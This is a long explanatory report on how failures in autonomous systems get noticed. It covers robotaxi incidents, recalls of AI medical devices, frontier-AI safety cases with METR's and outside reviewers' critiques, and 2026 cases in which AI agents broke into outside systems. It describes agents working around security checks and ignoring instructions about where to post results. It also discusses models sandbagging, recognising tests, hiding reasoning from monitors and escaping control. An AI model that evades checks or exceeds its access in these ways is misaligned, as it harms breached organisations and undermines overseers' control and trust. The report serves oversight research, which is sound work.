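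In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. Using that rate as a rough benchmark, Waymo's cars would have been in about 6 by June 2026. Even if their true rate were the same as the human one, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing 2 or fewer, regardless of who was at fault.

Serious injuries are more informative for now. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 instead of 58. A fleet with so few serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones. But the link could be weaker for driving software than for human drivers, because software may have rare failures that are unusually likely to kill.

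### Who noticed the failures

Crash rates show how well a fleet does on average. The cases below show how particular faults came to light, and the company's own monitoring was not always first:

| Failure | Who noticed | How soon | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise staff, from the car's video | By the next morning | California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled its software |
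| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025 | A bystander in Atlanta, and cameras on school buses in Austin | Over several months | Waymo changed its software and issued a recall |
| A Waymo car enters a flooded road in San Antonio, 2026 | Waymo | The same day | Waymo restricted its service and issued a recall |

### Cruise's collision and what it left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and stopped on top of her. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car would normally pull over to reduce risk. It tried to do so with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse.

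Cruise's car recorded what happened and staff watched the video within hours, but the company failed to tell regulators about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff at those meetings planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video at some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

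California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars the following month. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

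The Standing General Order allowed the government to punish Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first report, but did not prevent the omission. Outsiders could not judge Cruise's wider record either. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but without mileage data they could not tell whether that number was high.

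### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus that was letting children off. The video reached the press, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

The best evidence came from Austin, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally. By late November, the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused. The district said the violations continued after Waymo told it that new software would fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars.

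The Austin cameras worked as a safety performance indicator should. They counted a specific dangerous event on the same routes every school day and showed that a software change had not solved the problem. But the cameras belonged to the bus system, and a city without them might have noticed only a few of the violations. Nobody was hurt in the cases the district reported, so crash counts would not have included them.

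The recall did not end the problem either. In Austin in January 2026, the car had already stopped for the school bus when the remote agent made the mistake, so better detection of school buses could not have prevented it.

### Waymo and the floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. The software responded inadequately to a hazard the sensors had found.

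Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate that same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It might have been able to act even sooner, since a news story quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, a post on the Texas blog Off the Kuff, called this the second recent flooding incident involving a Waymo car in San Antonio.

The restrictions reduced the chance that a car would meet a flood but did not make the software stop at one. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and told Waymo to file an amended report. On 20 May, a storm hit Atlanta and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. Waymo did not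 answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

A passenger in Atlanta said her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. As in the Cruise collision, the car tried to reach a safe place but did not interpret its surroundings well enough to identify one.

By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville. Halting service is a crude but sensible response when a company knows its cars may drive into a flood and cannot yet fix the software.

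### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. In July 2026, it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. Its cars later had eight similar incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

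The California DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the construction workers in their path. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It issued a second recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so crash data would not have shown the problem. Counting entries into closed lanes would have given a much earlier warning, and the July recall had given Waymo an obvious reason to count them. Eight incidents occurred in about five weeks, and a count could have led the company to restrict freeway trips before the police and the DMV had to deal with the problem.

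### Medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar reporting system for medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE. It does not record how often people use each device, so, as with crash reports without mileage, the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

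Harm is also harder to notice in medicine. A car crash is obvious to everyone at the scene, but a tumour that software missed may go undetected for months. Doctors may then blame the delay on the disease, or on the radiologist who agreed with the software.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 devices, nearly all of them about a handful of products. It seems more likely that many problems go unreported than that the other devices are very safe. Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system is better suited to devices that break than to software that gradually becomes less accurate, for instance because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

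*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

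An early recall can mean that monitoring caught a fault quickly or that testing before release was too weak to find it. The link with missing clinical validation suggests that weak testing is at least part of the explanation. Many AI devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing device, often without a clinical trial, so the software may not be properly tested until it is used on patients.

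Most of these devices only advise a clinician, but a few work without a clinician checking each output. LumineticsCore, which the FDA first authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose throughout the day without anyone approving each change. The totals for reports and recalls combine both kinds of device, so they can't show whether more errors reach patients when no clinician checks the output.

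## Can safety cases and outside review justify deploying a frontier AI model?

Regulators can count crashes and recalls, even if they miss some. Developers of frontier AI models worry most about harms that have not happened yet, such as a model secretly weakening its developer's security software, so there are no accidents to count. Some developers have turned to safety cases instead, and outsiders have begun to review them.

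### How safety cases reached AI companies

Two papers from 2024, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, did much to introduce the idea of safety cases for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that both papers justify the idea by the use of safety cases in other industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI risks, started a research programme on safety cases, also in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches of what they might look like. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

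Safety cases for AI models typically rely on three kinds of argument, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause a given harm. In a control argument, it claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. In an alignment argument, it claims that the model is unlikely to try to cause the harm.

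Suppose a company's programmers use a model to help write security software, and managers worry that it will plant a hidden flaw. The company could argue that the model is not skilled enough to hide a flaw from a reviewer, that every change goes through checks that would find one, or that the model has no inclination to plant one. The first argument is the easiest to test, because the company can ask the model to hide flaws and count how many the reviewers find. But it no longer holds once a later model is good enough at hiding them. The argument that the model has no inclination to plant flaws could outlast such improvements, but it needs evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking, which is hard to get from a test.

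Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers test whether an aircraft part survives a bird strike, but that test is only one piece of evidence in a safety argument based on years of design decisions. Most safety cases for AI argue that the finished model passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to start before training and cover decisions such as whether to change the training data so that a model learns less about biological weapons. They add that older industries' experience is no reason to use safety cases for AI if AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods. That experience is weak evidence anyway, since nobody has shown how much safety cases reduced accidents.

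Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But that does not show that reading both kinds of case would be a mistake, and a risk case could serve the same purpose as a counter-case.

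A safety case also needs a definition of acceptable risk, like the taxi company's limit on injury crashes. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many policies used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only published policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

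### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two steps:

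- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to sabotage it. Although this is an inability argument, it depends on human oversight working.

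DeepMind supports the second step with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to take an opportunity to misbehave and then hide the evidence. In another, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system does not detect it. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, it has to infer that it must edit a configuration file to finish a task. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

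DeepMind only needs to be right about one of the two abilities. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness (both figures are invented). If the two judgements are independent, that person can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But the model might have done badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Because that could make both judgements wrong together, the combined figure would be closer to 80%. The argument also depends on its first step, that severe harm requires both abilities. Someone who is only 70% confident in that step can get at most 70% confidence from the argument, however many tests the model fails.

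### What six outside reviewers found

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. The company explained what it meant by its top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

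They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, setting out the argument clearly and listing some of its weaknesses. They also liked the choice of an inability argument, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has the right goals.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The public summary released with Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety policy. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, many of their criticisms show how much work remains rather than that the company released the model carelessly.

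DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and in another paper its researchers had left the exact threshold to society. So Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused that much harm, because DeepMind's first step assumes this does not happen.

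Two main examples show how much damage a single software change can do. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the change got past ordinary controls without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

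Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so only CrowdStrike's update is a counter-example by their definition. The update disproves the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose. Still, a saboteur might only need to make one change that looks like an honest mistake, which probably takes much less skill than DeepMind assumed.

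The safety case was also unclear about its scope. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android and Chrome. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of a deployed system, listing eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model itself. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that could never work out the layout of a company's network could still get it from an employee who pastes it into a prompt. The model could also do serious damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

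Barrett and colleagues judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted weakly against it. They treated the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct ones because nine were so similar. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities these tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment.

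They also tried to weigh the evidence as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but reported no figures because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The exercise made them think harder about the evidence, but its results "were not directly useful".

Finally, they wrote three counter-cases. None of them argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm, only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion:

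| Counter-case | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| The tests cannot show that the abilities are absent | DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, and the tests measure behaviour in a few situations |
| Human oversight may not work as well as DeepMind assumes | Models work faster than people can review, and reviewers get tired and trust the output too much |
| Testing the product is not enough | The company also needs control over updates, reliable test software, independent governance and a good safety culture |

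The objection about oversight is the most damaging because it undermines the first step, and no test of Gemini can fix that. DeepMind's results support the objection. In its test of whether models can steer a person's decision, they did so unnoticed 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind had listed several similar doubts, but it did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The full review took four person-months, but team members, especially those with more experience of AI and safety assurance, had noted many of the same problems on first reading the paper. Barrett and colleagues say that in a closer exchange with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A company that consulted a few experienced critics before finishing its safety case could probably fix many of these problems with little effort.

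### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has had much more access to a developer. It reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. These reports resemble safety cases. Anthropic lists ways sabotage could happen, such as hiding a flaw in code or poisoning a future model's training data, and argues that each contributes little risk.

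The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read an unredacted copy and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that training had not taught the model to hide its capabilities. METR then tried to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, as an auditor might. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched those answers.

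One of METR's questions led to an important correction. These models can write out their reasoning before answering, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model penalised in training for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first told METR that such penalties had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

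METR's first version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version, which came after Anthropic dealt with many of the original issues, lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, although it thought the models might be able to pursue bad goals without revealing them in their written reasoning. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR and its internal reviewers, but did not endorse every concern. It published the report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

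The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made four general claims, and METR disagreed most about the third:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agrees |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees |
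| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the reasoning |

The second claim gives much less assurance if the third is wrong, because an assessment would also find nothing if the model were hiding its goals. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. The model had also misbehaved in ways the assessment had not caught. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

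Anthropic's evidence about the model's abilities was weaker still. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, so the final count was zero. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Employees may well change a worrying answer if their employer contacts only those who gave one.

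METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about common problems, but weak evidence about a rare catastrophe or a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. METR's review also cannot have justified the release, because the model was already out.

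Anthropic revised this report too, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues as a result. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes. But the improvements to the report could reflect better safeguards or just better explanations, and some of METR's recommendations for the safeguards were still outstanding. One was that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its employees' use of the coding tool Claude Code, up from 10%.

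In May 2026 METR published another review, of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) again criticised the use of a staff survey, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the company's newer Claude Mythos Preview. As with the earlier report, METR (2026) reviewed a version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

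### How independent the reviewers were

Barrett and colleagues needed little permission from DeepMind because they worked from published documents, but they could not see what the company had left out. METR saw confidential material and had to accept conditions in return:

| | Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Published papers and policies | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
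| Company's influence on publication | Could comment on a draft | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing | Could veto the whole review; METR reworded one minor issue |
| Conclusion | Weak support for the claim about deployment | Risk is low | Risk is very low but not negligible |

Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. In future, METR wants companies to be able only to redact sensitive information. A veto is still a serious weakness, because a company could use it to block a review that found something alarming.

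METR does not accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. That removes the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But METR still depends on companies to grant that access. It also had to trust much of what Anthropic told it, and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into training. These reviews probably fall between the first and second levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR would be unlikely to catch a company that was determined to deceive it.

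METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a separate assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave it more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. METR also chose the questions itself instead of checking a company's argument, which makes it easier to find a danger that the company left out.

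### Safety cases for training and embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during tests, and in September the company proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. OpenAI writes in a policy statement that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". The proposal partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' objection that safety cases for AI start too late.

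A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished model, because training is meant to produce the abilities that must be missing for an inability argument to hold. Suppose a company lets training continue as long as the model can hide a security flaw from reviewers in fewer than 10% of attempts. On day 30 the rate is 2%, and it then doubles every ten days, reaching the limit around day 53. If the company doesn't test again until day 60, it finds a rate of 16% and has been training a model above the limit for about a week. If it tests every ten days, it finds 8% on day 50 and can stop in time, but only if it allows for further growth and doesn't continue just because 8% is below the limit. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what would make it invalid sooner. DeepMind had said informally that its case would hold for the immediate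 successors of the models tested, for up to four months.

The company also needs a way to stop quickly between tests. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must halt a process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert from its monitoring systems is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Unresolved doubt therefore counts against continuing, as it does under Assurance 2.0. The rule's effectiveness depends heavily on who can declare an alert false, since interrupting a training run is expensive and the people running it have a reason to explain alerts away. Likewise, if the team that wants to continue training also approves the safety case, OpenAI's proposal would add little to an internal review.

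Outsiders working inside the company could provide a check. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded" evaluators from outside organisations, and Anthropic committed to having them. ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. An evaluator present during training could see a worrying result before the company has decided how to describe it. METR's reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, began with a report the company had already written.

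Access is not enough, because evaluators may not report what they find, just as some Boeing employees kept safety concerns from the FAA. An embedded evaluator is more likely to speak up if another organisation pays them, the company cannot choose their replacement, and they can report directly to someone with the power to stop a training run. The public also needs to know when a company refuses evaluators access.

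Outsiders have kept working with both companies since the pledges. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents. In October they reported a number of new vulnerabilities. METR also published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had done a similar exercise on Anthropic's monitoring in March, so this work might have happened anyway without the pledges. Three weeks were enough to find problems, but an evaluator would need much longer inside a company to see how managers respond when a safety concern delays a product.

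### Can tests of an opaque model support high confidence?

Barrett and colleagues argue that testing an opaque model from the outside can never provide enough confidence for a system that could cause severe harm. Engineers typically have to show that such a system's chance of failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can do this by testing alone. By the rule used for the taxis' crash-free miles, showing this would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

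Even that number holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model would sabotage 1 in 100 tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises none, it has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without being caught. If it recognises 90% of them, only the other 100 can reveal sabotage, and the chance rises to 37%. If it recognises all of them, it always passes, so the results are no evidence of how it behaves in use, however many tests are run. METR therefore asked Anthropic to measure how often its models recognise tests and how this changes their behaviour.

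The one-in-a-billion standard may be too strict for many uses of AI. It suits flight control systems, where a failure can kill everyone on board within minutes. A model that drafts code for a person to check has fewer ways to cause a disaster, and Anthropic does not claim such a small risk for Opus 4.6. Companies can also use evidence other than tests, such as how they trained the model, what they find by examining its internal workings and what it can access. But for a model with broad access to Google's systems, a standard closer to aviation's seems reasonable, and none of the cases described here comes close to it.

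A safety case can currently justify only a limited claim. A company might reasonably claim that a particular version of a model, with specified tools and for the next few months, is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Tests can support this claim if the model's capabilities are far below the dangerous level, because even imprecise tests can then lead to the right conclusion. The size of this gap matters more than the number of tests, and it shrinks as models improve.

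Safety cases that rely on a model being unable to cause serious harm may already have only a small margin of safety. In early 2026, METR judged that AI agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* accordingly gives separate guidance on whether agents could get away with serious harm and on whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment. As models become too capable for companies to argue that they cannot cause serious harm, companies will have to rely more on safeguards that detect harmful actions as a model attempts them, or on evidence that it would not try.

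## Has monitoring kept AI agents within their limits?

In the incidents that became public in 2026, monitoring often did not keep AI agents within their limits. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations. Where the dates are known, the developers found out between nine days and several months later. But most of these agents were in tests that their developers' closest monitoring did not cover, so the incidents are better evidence of where companies monitored than of how well their monitors work.

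### What a monitor can read

A monitor can track which commands an agent runs, which tools it uses and, through its network traffic, which computers it contacts. It can also read the agent's written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. This may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out.

| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | Why it may miss a problem |
|---|---|---|
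| Actions | A command that deletes files or uses someone else's password | Steps that look harmless one by one can add up to harm |
| Network traffic | A connection to a computer outside the test | Much legitimate work also needs outside connections |
| Written reasoning | An intention to break a rule | The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading |

Agents produce far too much text for people to read, so software usually reviews it first, and people mostly see what the software flags. The software may apply fixed rules, such as an alert for any connection to the internet, or it may be another AI model that checks whether the agent is still doing what its user asked.

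### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A live monitor can stop an agent before it does harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after its models broke into outside systems. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests ended.

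Reviewing a sample of transcripts can miss rare events, just as an auditor's sample can. Three of the four incidents Anthropic has disclosed each occurred in a single test run. Transcript review also happens too late to prevent the harm.

Blocking can also interrupt harmless work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and go badly out of bounds in 10 of them. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the harmless tasks. If it blocks every task it flags, it interrupts about 500 harmless tasks a day. If it sends the flagged tasks to reviewers instead, they have to find 9 real problems among about 509 alerts, and may well start to assume that every alert is false.

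### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and wrote openly that it was doing so.

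OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

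This returns some of the supervisor's job to the user, but only when the monitor prompts them. The user may also judge poorly, because they want the task finished and have probably dismissed false alarms before.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It said the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but gave no numbers, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. At least one of these severity judgements is debatable. The model had issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine, and the harm was small because the command happened to time out before it ran.

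OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The strength of this evidence depends on how often employees used the model, which OpenAI did not say. By the rule used for the taxis' crash-free miles, 3,000 sessions without a serious incident would support a serious-incident rate below 1 in 1,000 sessions, if the monitor would have noticed every such incident.

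### Who noticed the incidents, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI staff found evidence that the company's own agents were involved in the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

Other cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news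 report, says Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The report calls the Gemini incident the first known case of its kind, but the earliest Anthropic incident dates from January.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run.

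| Incident | Date of the event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected heard from the developer | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September, Australian time |
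| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in a later review | August | No firm date | After 31 August |
| Gemini gets into three companies' systems | May | Unclear | No firm date | No firm date | No firm date |
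| OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions | 20 September | Unclear | No firm date | No firm date | By 25 September |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after they first obtained secret data from the company's servers. Anthropic found its earliest April incident at least 12 weeks after it happened, and its January incident at least six months after.

The Medicare delay is the best documented. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the event. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took another 30 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". After finding its first three incidents, Anthropic took three days to notify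 the organisations it could reach. Better monitoring might have shortened the 54 days, but the other 30 depended on how OpenAI handled what it already knew.

The notification was an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took five days to tell the country's cyber security agency. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

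The organisations whose systems were breached often did not notice. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice, but it runs a large technical platform, and a small company might not do as well.

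### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's monitoring picked up signs of trouble weeks before the attack. OpenAI gives this chronology in its technical report:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate action |
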